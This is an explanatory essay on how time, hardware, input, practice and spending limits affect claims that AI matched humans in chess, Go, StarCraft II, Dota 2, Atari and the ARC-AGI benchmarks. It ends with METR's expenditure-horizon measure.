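A rating gap between programs may also not mean the same thing against people. A participant in the forum discussion with Kaufman asked how anyone knew that programs that do better against other programs also do better against humans. Kaufman replied that the best programs would now win nearly every game against people, so only handicap games could answer the question. He later guessed that a program limited to 0.015 seconds per move would be evenly matched with strong grandmasters who had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, or about 2,000 times as long to think. The participant still objected that a program rated 3400 might perform like one rated 3040 against humans, and that handicap games wouldn't reveal it. By 2006 this objection mattered much less to the question of whether programs or people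 were ahead, since programs were also beating champions in matches.

Rating lists also differ in how they handle hardware. The Swedish association tests on a standard computer and replaces it with a faster one every few years, so gains by its yearly leaders come from both better programs and better processors. CCRL, a rating list run by chess-program enthusiasts, uses a reference processor. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes CCRL's blitz list, which allows two minutes plus one second a move on an Intel processor from 2013. A tester with a machine twice as fast can halve the time to get comparable results. A milestone can use either method, but it will be reached later if the hardware is fixed.

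Hippke measured how much of the progress came from hardware by playing the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess engine Stockfish against each other. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one, but good desktop processors became only about eight times as fast over that period. That eightfold increase closed 189 rating points of the gap, which was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Faster hardware therefore explains between 30% and 50% of the gain, so a program confined to a 2013 computer would have taken roughly 1.4 to 2 times as long to improve by the same amount. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less but expected the result to hold for longer ones.

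### A modern program on a 1994 computer

In an earlier and better-known experiment, described in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how old a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level using the best modern program. "Hardware overhang" is his term for when computers are already fast enough for a task and only the program is missing.

He had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of its type, play 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. To slow a copy down, he limited the number of positions it could examine in a game. The older programs already had ratings, so the results put the slowed copies on the same scale. He then used published speed tests to convert each limit into a processor speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), assuming tournament time limits. Finally, he looked up the year processors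 of each speed came out. He thought his speeds could be off by about 20% and was certain they were off by less than 50%. He thought his years could be off by up to two.

At around 100,000 MIPS, typical of a computer from 2019, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS, so Hippke concluded that with modern software an ordinary computer could have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

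These figures also give an exchange rate between hardware and playing strength. Going from 100,000 to 68 MIPS cuts the speed by a factor of about 1,470, which is 10.5 halvings, because $2^{10.5}$ is about 1,450. The rating drops by 550 points over those halvings:

$$\frac{3400 - 2850}{10.5} \approx 52 \text{ points per halving}$$

Thinking time and hardware speed are interchangeable for a search program, so the same rate applies to the clock. Cutting the time from three minutes a move to five seconds is a 36-fold reduction, or about 5.2 halvings, and should lower the program's rating by about 270 points. It would then score about 17% against a previously equal opponent whose own play didn't change.

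Hippke writes that the rating scales approximately with the square of the computing power, but his chart contradicts this. Its computing-power axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. If ratings grew with the square, halving the computing power would divide the rating by four, and Stockfish 8 would drop from 3400 to 850.

### Why 52 points is only an average

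The chart isn't a straight line all the way down, either. In 2021 Hippke repeated the experiment with a fuller description of his method, after the AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked related questions. He played Stockfish 8 against a copy with half the time, then that copy against one with a quarter, and so on through 12 halvings. Some of the results were:

| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
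|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The gain from each doubling falls unevenly, from hundreds of Elo points near the bottom to very few near the top. In a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass says that programs used to gain about 70 points from a doubling of speed and that the best ones now gain almost nothing.

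The estimated rating loss from a faster clock therefore depends on the program's starting strength. At 17.5 million positions a move, Stockfish 8 plays far above human level, and dividing its time by 36 lowers its rating by about 215 points, fairly close to the 270 from the average rate. But it matches Kasparov at only about 85,000 positions a move. Dividing that by 36 leaves about 2,400, and its rating falls below 1900, the level of an average club player.

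Some of these losses may be exaggerated. Hippke noted that testing Stockfish against other versions of itself inflates the differences, as it did in the Stockfish team's own tests. Games between very unequal programs are little help in measuring the gap, because the weaker one hardly ever scores. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games that Hippke ran against a current version of Stockfish, so the gap is enormous, but its size can't be estimated from that result.

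### 1994, 1997 or earlier

The original experiment found that Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1994. The repeat moved that date to 1997. Hippke considered the new date more accurate because he had used measured Stockfish speeds on real computers instead of estimating them from MIPS. He warned that his matching of speeds to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

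However, the new date doesn't seem to follow from his table. To get through 85,000 positions in 22.5 seconds, a program needs a speed of about 3,800 positions a second. His list of measured speeds has a 33 MHz computer from 1989 at 1,000 a second and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200, so the date should be around 1993. At three minutes a move, the program would need fewer than 500 positions a second, and the 1989 computer was already twice that fast.

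The most likely explanation is that the chart treats positions per move as positions per second, which amounts to giving the program one second a move. Hippke matched 200,000 positions a second to the year 2000 and 100 million to about 2021. If speeds grew by a constant percentage each year over that period and just before it, 85,000 a second matches 1997 almost exactly. If the chart did make this substitution, an unstated time limit moved the date by eight years or more.

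The true date is probably in the early 1990s or a little before. One participant in Kaufman's forum discussion, using the same speeds for old processors, guessed that on the 1989 computer the later Stockfish 11 could play about evenly at long time limits against grandmasters rated 2650 to 2700, and that on the 1995 computer it could beat Magnus Carlsen. Nobody has played these games, and every date here assumes that ratings from games between programs carry over to games against people.

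Some other conditions matter less. Hippke gave the program a constant amount of memory, more than a typical computer had in 1994, but he found that memory adds only a few points. Databases of solved endgames add about 50. Thinking during the opponent's turn helps a program about as much as 30% more time. However, rewriting Stockfish specifically for old processors might make it a few times faster.

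The date also depends on the type of program. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing for the same rating. Hippke found that neural programs lose strength much faster on slow machines, especially without a graphics processor, and that some old computers couldn't run the larger networks at all. Repeating his experiment with only neural programs would therefore give a later date.

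### Hindsight supplied the program

The main objection to a date like 1994 is that Stockfish 8 didn't come out until 2016, after two more decades of work on chess programming. Hippke's experiment shows what 1994 hardware could have done with that program. It would be odd to say that computers reached human level in a year when no computer could play that well at tournament speed.

Stockfish can run on a 1994 computer, but it wouldn't clearly count as feasible in 1994 even under the expert survey's broad definition, by which a well-funded lab would need less than a year to build it. A lab in 1994 would have had to discover the methods as well as write the code, and it would have lacked the computers to develop them. Stockfish's developers test changes to the program by playing thousands of fast games, and in the time a modern computer takes to do that, a 1994 computer would have examined only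 a tiny fraction as many positions.

The experiment is more useful for predicting future milestones. How soon a given computer can do a task depends partly on software, and better software may make today's hardware sufficient. In chess, better software was equivalent to 10 years or more of hardware progress. Chess alone can't show whether other problems would see similar gains. Hippke proposed checking some of them, such as speech and image recognition, and expected many to run into memory limits.

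### Time limits in Go

In chess, slow games were the harder test for machines, but in Go, fast games seemed harder for DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on equal terms. In October 2015 it played ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion. The five formal games gave each player an hour, then overtime of 30 seconds per move plus a small reserve. The five informal games had only the overtime. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2.

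The difference is too small to show that faster games suited Fan Hui. Even if the time limit had no effect, there would be a 22% chance that both of AlphaGo's losses fell in the informal games. The two sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match. Without that agreement, one person could have reported a 5–0 win and another an 8–2 win.

Hardware could have changed the verdict more easily. AlphaGo played Fan Hui on a network of machines with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. DeepMind rated that version at 3140 and a single-machine version, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, at 2890. Fan Hui's rating on the same scale was 2908. The program was well above him on the network and about equal to him on one machine, though the scale is rough because it depends on a single human player. The extra hardware amounts to about four and a half doublings, worth about 55 points each, which is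 very close to the average gain per doubling for Stockfish.

Later matches used longer time limits. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 with two hours per player. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0 with three hours per player, running on a single machine. Between those matches it won all 60 games in a fast online series against top professionals, most with 20 or 30 seconds a move, so by May 2017 no reasonable choice of time limit would have changed the conclusion.

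Go programs passed the best humans at every speed within about two years, while chess programs took more than a decade. Much of the difference comes from how quickly the programs were improving. The best chess programs gained about 58 rating points a year, so a change in the rules worth 270 points moves the date they passed the best humans by nearly five years. DeepMind's ratings for AlphaGo rose by about 1,700 points between the Fan Hui match and the online games 15 months later. Those ratings come mostly from games between versions of the program, so they probably overstate the gain against people. But even if the true gain was half as large, 270 points would have moved the date by about five months.

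## Evening out speed, inputs and practice

Chess and Go players take turns and see the whole board, so limits on time and hardware address most of what could be unequal in a match against a machine. Video games add differences in speed and inputs, and in any game the program may have practised for longer than any person has lived.

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, sorted the usual complaints about such contests into seven dimensions of fairness:

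| Dimension | What would have to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | A program receives every unit's health as a number, while a person has to click on each unit |
| Output | The possible actions, and their speed and precision | A program gives orders without moving a mouse |
| Experience | Time spent on this game and similar ones | A program has played for centuries |
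| Knowledge | Information compiled by others | A chess program looks up its opening moves |
| Compute | Computing power | A program examines millions of positions |
| Psychological | Fear, tiredness and other states that affect play | Only the person gets nervous |
| Common sense | General knowledge of the world | Only the person can guess that coins are good and fire is bad |

Organisers of contests between people usually set explicit rules for input and output, such as weight classes and drug bans, and treat other differences as part of a player's skill. People admire a grandmaster for knowing more openings or staying calm, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

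### Whether any contest can be fair

Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a person and a machine can be fair in all seven ways. Suppose the organisers of a chess match try to make it fair by helping the person. They could let the person consult the program's opening database, then provide spare boards for trying out variations, since the program does something similar when it searches. There is no obvious place to stop, and eventually the person is just playing the moves that a copy of the program recommends.

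The organisers could restrict the program instead, but everything a program does is following instructions, so anyone who objects to "mere calculation" can also object to whatever the restricted program still does. The effect of nerves is just as hard to equalise, because making a program blunder at tense moments would only make it worse at chess. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history of experiences.

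This is a strong argument against the claim they were criticising, that winning a game can show human-level intelligence. It matters much less for milestones, which need to be fair only in the ways that matter for their purpose. AlphaGo relied on a person to place its stones, but a robot arm wouldn't have made it a better Go player, so a Go milestone can ignore how the program physically makes its moves. Someone who wants to know whether a program plans better than a video-game professional has to limit how fast it clicks. Someone with a practical task in mind may want to keep the program's speed, which Canaan and colleagues agree could be extremely desirable there.

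But people can also choose the purpose after they see the result, as the arguments over StarCraft II show.

### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the results the following January and described the conditions as those of a professional match. Every game used the same map, and both players used Protoss, one of the game's three "races". TLO normally played a different race, but MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players.

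AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties, and it could observe everything visible on the map at once. A person sees one screenful at a time and has to use actions to move the camera. For a live exhibition match in January, DeepMind used a new version that also had to move the camera, and MaNa beat it.

Short training, rather than the camera, may explain the loss. The new version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the versions that beat MaNa. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) also considered a third explanation, that AlphaStar had exploitable flaws all along and MaNa needed six games to find one. He thought the camera and the short training mattered more, partly because the new version seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map.

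DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions rather than its click rate, reactions or view of the map. As evidence, it cited internal ratings on which a version limited to a camera view was almost as strong as one without that limit. Those ratings come from games between versions of AlphaStar, which could share weaknesses that a person would exploit. The comparison was also designed to test the effect of the view, so it can't rule out an advantage from clicking speed.

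### How an average hides a burst

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar was slower on average than the two professionals it played, with 277 APM to MaNa's 390 and TLO's 678. It took 350 milliseconds on average to react. But five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

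A cap on average actions per minute (APM) limits the total number of actions in a game but not when a program uses them. Suppose the cap is 180 APM, AlphaStar's average in its second game against MaNa. At that rate, a program takes 15 actions in five seconds. At 500 APM it takes about 42, and it can make up for the extra 27 by playing at 153 APM for the next minute. It could repeat this all game without its average going above 180.

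Korzekwa's analysis of that second game shows why the timing of peak speed matters. Over their fastest five seconds, MaNa reached 615 APM and AlphaStar reached 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak while giving precisely timed orders to individual units in the battle that probably won it the game.

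Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. The players' combat bursts mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM. Some were higher, but he wasn't confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 once he set aside repeated keypresses and orders unrelated to the fighting. In its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 six times. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

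He picked the bursts by hand from a small number of games, so the human limit could be somewhat higher than he found. His results are still enough to reject average APM as a measure of fair speed, but they can't show whether AlphaStar would have won at human speed.

### Grandmaster under tighter limits

A cap on actions in each short period limits bursts directly. In October 2019, DeepMind presented a version of AlphaStar that had to use the camera and had stronger limits on its actions (DeepMind, 2019). It could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute, which rules out a burst of 42 actions.

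This version played on the game's European servers and reached Grandmaster, the top league. According to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*, it did so with all three races. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put it in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, or about 135 people. AlphaStar still received data about units rather than the screen image, so it didn't meet the StarCraft milestone in the 2016 expert survey, which specified video.

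The conditions were fairer than in December 2018, but ranking among the best 135 players in Europe is a weaker result than beating one of the world's strongest professionals 5–0. Korzekwa (2020) dated superhuman StarCraft play to 2018, which means counting the wins by the version that had faster bursts of actions and a full view of the map. Neither result would meet a rule that required the AI to beat top professionals while using a camera and with a cap on bursts.

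### OpenAI Five's reactions and heroes

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players. OpenAI's program for it, OpenAI Five, beat a team of semi-professionals in 2018, lost to professionals later that year, and beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. Canaan and colleagues report that it then won 99.4% of its competitive games over four days of open play, although one human team beat it ten times in a row.

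OpenAI gave the program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. Mike Cook, an AI researcher who was positive about the project overall, still pointed to moments when it interrupted spells or combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. A delay that is the same in every situation doesn't reproduce human reactions very well. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to press a button when an expected light comes on, but takes longer to notice one spell in a crowded fight, recognise it and decide what to do.

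It also received the health and attack value of every unit in sight, whereas a person has to click on units one at a time to see them. It acted by naming an ability and a target, and could even specify a delay of a few frames, while a person has to combine keypresses with imprecise mouse movements. A Motherboard article called these advantages "basically cheating", since tournaments have disqualified people for using programmable mice.

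The restrictions on the game itself are a separate issue because they applied to both sides. In early matches neither team could fight Roshan, a powerful monster that teams often compete over, and every player had an invulnerable courier for carrying items. OpenAI dropped most of these rules before the 2018 matches against professionals but kept a limited choice of heroes. In the match against OG, both teams chose from the same 17 of the game's 117 heroes. That made the contest even in one sense, but professionals have learned how a far larger set of heroes work together and against each other, and most of that knowledge was useless here. OpenAI's system clearly beat the world champions at Dota 2 with 17 heroes in April 2019, but whether that counts as beating them at Dota 2 is open to dispute.

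### Two hours of practice or forty years

Each version of AlphaStar had up to 200 years of playing time, which DeepMind fitted into 14 days by running many games at once. StarCraft II came out in 2010, so neither professional could have had more than eight and a half years with it. This difference in practice doesn't affect how well a machine can play, but it matters a great deal if the question is how quickly a machine can learn something new, as a person does in a new job.

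The human tester whose scores set the Atari baseline practiced each game for about two hours. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to beat the tester at Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second.

Researchers have therefore also tested programs under a practice limit known as Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action usually lasts four frames, so a program gets 400,000 frames per game, or about an hour and 50 minutes of play. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program by Weirui Ye and colleagues, reached a mean of about 190% of the human baseline under this limit and a median slightly above 100%. It therefore matched or beat the tester on at least half of the games after about the same amount of practice.

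A milestone that limits a program to as many games as a human plays can be reached before or after one that requires it to beat the best human, because they measure different things. EfficientZero did well on the first but fell far short of the second, since most world records are far above the tester's scores. Agent57 beat some of the records, but only after decades' worth of play. A forecaster who left out the practice limit could count either program as human-level at Atari.

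Even a strict two-hour limit doesn't make the practice equal. The tester already had an adult's eyesight and common sense and may have played similar games before, while the program had to learn from scratch what a ladder or a ball does. But the program can train on its recorded play many times over, and its designers can try out many versions on the same games without those hours counting toward the limit.

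### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a more recent benchmark that counts practice as part of the score. It has 135 small puzzle games, each with several levels. Neither people nor machines receive instructions, so they have to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions give no advantage.

The score depends on how many actions a machine needs the first time it plays a game, compared with people who are also playing it for the first time. Exploring therefore costs as much as carrying out a plan. Only moves in the game count, so a machine can think for as long as it likes between them. For each level that it completes:

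$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the machine's number of actions, $h$ is the human baseline for the level, and $S$ is the level score. An unfinished level scores zero. Because the ratio is squared, a machine that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% rather than 50%. The equation printed in the technical report also squares the cap, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both set the maximum at 115%.

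The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, because early levels are easy and luck can sometimes solve them. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level (= weight) | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
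| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The total is 6.46 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is about 43%. A machine's game score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, which is 10/15 here, or about 67%. If the machine had finished level 5 in 100 actions, its score would have been 51%. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

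To save money, the foundation stops a machine that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level. But levels come in a fixed order, so a machine stopped on level 2 cannot attempt the later ones, which are worth more.

### The median of those who finished

At first the human baseline for each level was the second-best of about ten players. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced this with the median player and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. Under the old baseline, one player's lucky choice could set a standard that others had little chance of matching. The old cap also kept a player who did poorly on one level below 100% overall, even if they easily beat the baseline on all the others. Together the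 changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The median here covers only the people who completed the level, and many didn't. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished every level. When the number of finishers is even, the rule takes the slower of the middle pair, which makes the standard a little easier. Only two of 14 players finished the game bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two. A score of 100% still requires a machine to finish every game, which the typical person in the study did not do.

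### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

These scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes that it chooses to write down. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The GPT-6 scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other two rows from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results released on 4 December:

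| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. With the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored using a different harness, a mismatch that The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% in OpenAI's own test when it could keep its reasoning.

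The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with each other because it gives them all the same interface. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so a test that discards a model's reasoning between moves adds a handicap that no human player had. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings if they are available to all of a provider's customers and weren't developed for the benchmark.

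With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. If its action counts were the standard, a person playing at the human baseline would score about 23%. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to need far more exploration than people.

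The count starts with a machine's first move in a new game, so it leaves out earlier practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 showed a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but don't prove it. ARC Prize tries to limit the benefit of such training by making its private games differ from the public ones. The human players had probably played other video games too, so a rule against all related practice would disqualify them as well as the models. A milestone could instead limit a model's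 practice on similar puzzles, but outsiders can rarely check what a company trained its model on.

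## Setting a spending limit

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count a machine's thinking between moves, but thinking costs money. When ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% with the standard harness, it also reported that the run cost $26,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and draws a line through each model's results at different reasoning levels. These lines typically rise and then flatten, so a single score describes a model at only one price.

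Companies charge for language models by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. A model can use more tokens if it reasons longer before answering, attempts the same task several times, or runs as many copies in parallel. In 2024, ARC Prize found that OpenAI's o1-preview was about as accurate on its puzzles as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but took about ten times as long. It concluded that people comparing two systems now had to compare how much computing each used as well as their answers.

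### One attempt, best of k and majority vote

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 30% of its attempts. If it gets $k$ independent attempts and needs only one of them to be right, its chance of success is

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt. With $p = 0.3$, two attempts give 51%, five give 83% and ten give 97%. The model is no better at the problem than before, but someone who reports only the last figure makes it look nearly perfect.

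This rule is called *best of k*, or pass@k, and it assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. That is reasonable when a computer can check a proof or test a program. Otherwise the model has to choose which answer to submit. If it picks a correct answer only 60% of the time when it has one, its success rate falls from 97% to 58%.

A *majority vote* needs no checker, because the system submits the answer that most of its attempts agree on. The table compares the two rules for two invented models, counting a vote as correct only if more than half of the attempts give the right answer:

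| Attempts | 40% model: best of k | 40% model: majority | 60% model: best of k | 60% model: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 94% | 65% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% | 99% | 68% |
| 25 | >99.9% | 15% | >99.9% | 85% |

Voting makes a model more accurate if it is usually right and less accurate if it is usually wrong. Real votes often do better than the table suggests because wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to differ from each other, so a right answer that turns up 40% of the time may still be the most common.

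The formula also overstates how much repeated attempts raise the score on a whole benchmark. A model may average 30% because it solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Ten attempts would then raise its score to about 50%, while the formula gives 97%, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

People gain from extra attempts too. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that in one study of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle test from the same series as ARC-AGI-3, crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. But for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the puzzle solved it. A fair comparison for a model's best of ten attempts is therefore the combined score of the ten workers, not the average worker's score.

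Scoring on these puzzles often allows two attempts. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a pass@2 score for a model so small that training and testing it took about four hours on one graphics processor. With one attempt, the score would have been the same or lower.

If each attempt by a model costs $2, succeeds 30% of the time and is free to check, trying until one succeeds costs $6.67 on average. A person who charges $5 and always succeeds is cheaper, even though a single attempt by the model costs less than half as much.

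### o3 and the 85% threshold

In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored above or below 85% on the ARC-AGI-1 test, depending on how much OpenAI spent. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize offered a Grand Prize for scoring 85% and limited spending to $10,000 for its public leaderboard.

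ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two levels of computing, which OpenAI chose. These are the figures for the 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept out of public view:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Total cost | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | about $27 | 1.3 minutes |
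| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The second run used roughly 172 times as much computing as the first and scored 11.8 percentage points higher, which cut o3's failures about in half. In December 2024, a forecaster could say that AI had reached the milestone "AI scores 85% on ARC-AGI-1", but not if the milestone also specified "for under $10,000".

Neither run could have won the Grand Prize, which also required an efficient, open-source solution. The runs also weren't cheap compared with people, whom ARC Prize had paid about $5 per puzzle.

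These costs are estimates, because OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3 at the time of the test. ARC Prize has revised them twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models, and the table uses the latest assumption of $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize still lists one cost, for a different set of puzzles, that works out at about $600 per million tokens, apparently left over from an earlier revision. At that price, the cheaper run, which scored 75.7%, would have cost about $20,000 and also exceeded the limit. A dollar limit therefore needs either a price list and a date or an accompanying token limit.

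The spending limit mattered because the threshold happened to lie between o3's two scores. On the public evaluation puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% on the smaller budget and 91.5% on the larger one, both above the crowd-workers' average of 64%. Two people who tested the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Although those puzzles were a different set, o3 probably fell short of that standard on either budget.

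Customers couldn't buy the o3 preview that earned these scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released the following April scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At its high setting, it answered too few puzzles for a reliable score. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and didn't offer the preview's level of computing. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. For a forecaster interested in what businesses could use in early 2025, the 53% would have been more informative than the preview's scores.

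### From $4,560 to two cents

ARC Prize predicted in 2024 that costs would fall quickly, and they did. A year later it tested GPT-5.2 Pro and, in a note quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reported a score of 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. That was about 390 times cheaper than the expensive o3 run. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a score of 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle for a Chinese model dated 31 July 2026. That is roughly 200,000 times cheaper than the o3 run, less than 20 months later, and the score is slightly higher. The best scores are higher still, such as the 97.5% that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

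AI passed the 85% threshold with no spending limit by December 2024, and by July 2026 at the latest it had done so for less than the $5 that a person charged. The gap was at most about 19 months, on a task where costs fell unusually fast.

The gap may be much longer for other tasks, since ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019 and developers have had years to train models on similar puzzles. The same DeepSeek model scored only 61.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at $0.04 per puzzle. ARC Prize reports that the winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, which tightly limits computing, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% a year later, so limited budgets delayed success on that test too, but only briefly.

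### When the curves cross

Spending more on o3 could only help it meet the human standard, because that standard was fixed. When the person's budget grows along with the machine's, a larger budget can change whether the machine counts as human-level.

RE-Bench is a 2024 benchmark from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its tasks are open-ended problems in AI research engineering, with scores that keep rising as the solution improves. AI agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, and worse when both had longer. METR reports the same pattern on PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark. Agents make quick progress and then run out of useful ideas, while people start slowly, partly because they have to learn the problem, and keep improving.

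Suppose an agent with $200 makes a program 10% faster, while an engineer paid $200 has time for only a 2% gain. With $5,000 each, the agent reaches 15% and the engineer 30%. The agent optimises programs at human level or better on the smaller budget but not on the larger one, and a single score can't show this difference. A claim of human-level performance therefore needs to state either the budget it applies to or the budget at which the agent and the engineer perform equally well.

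The point where human and agent performance cross can also differ depending on whether the limit is set in hours or dollars, because an hour of an agent's work rarely costs the same as an hour of a person's. METR notes that even RE-Bench's comparison by spending leaves out the cost of the computing used for experiments.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed using the crossing itself as the measure. An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, money spent on the agent buys more progress, and above it, money spent on people does. If $A(x)$ is the agent's percentage gain after spending $x$ dollars and people need $c$ dollars for each 1% gain, the horizon is the budget $x^*$ at which

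$$A(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{c}$$

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In an earlier review, METR found that four of the first 77 records were credited to an AI agent and a person together. Nobody had disclosed what those agents cost to run or how often they had failed, so METR couldn't tell from the records whether the agents were good value.

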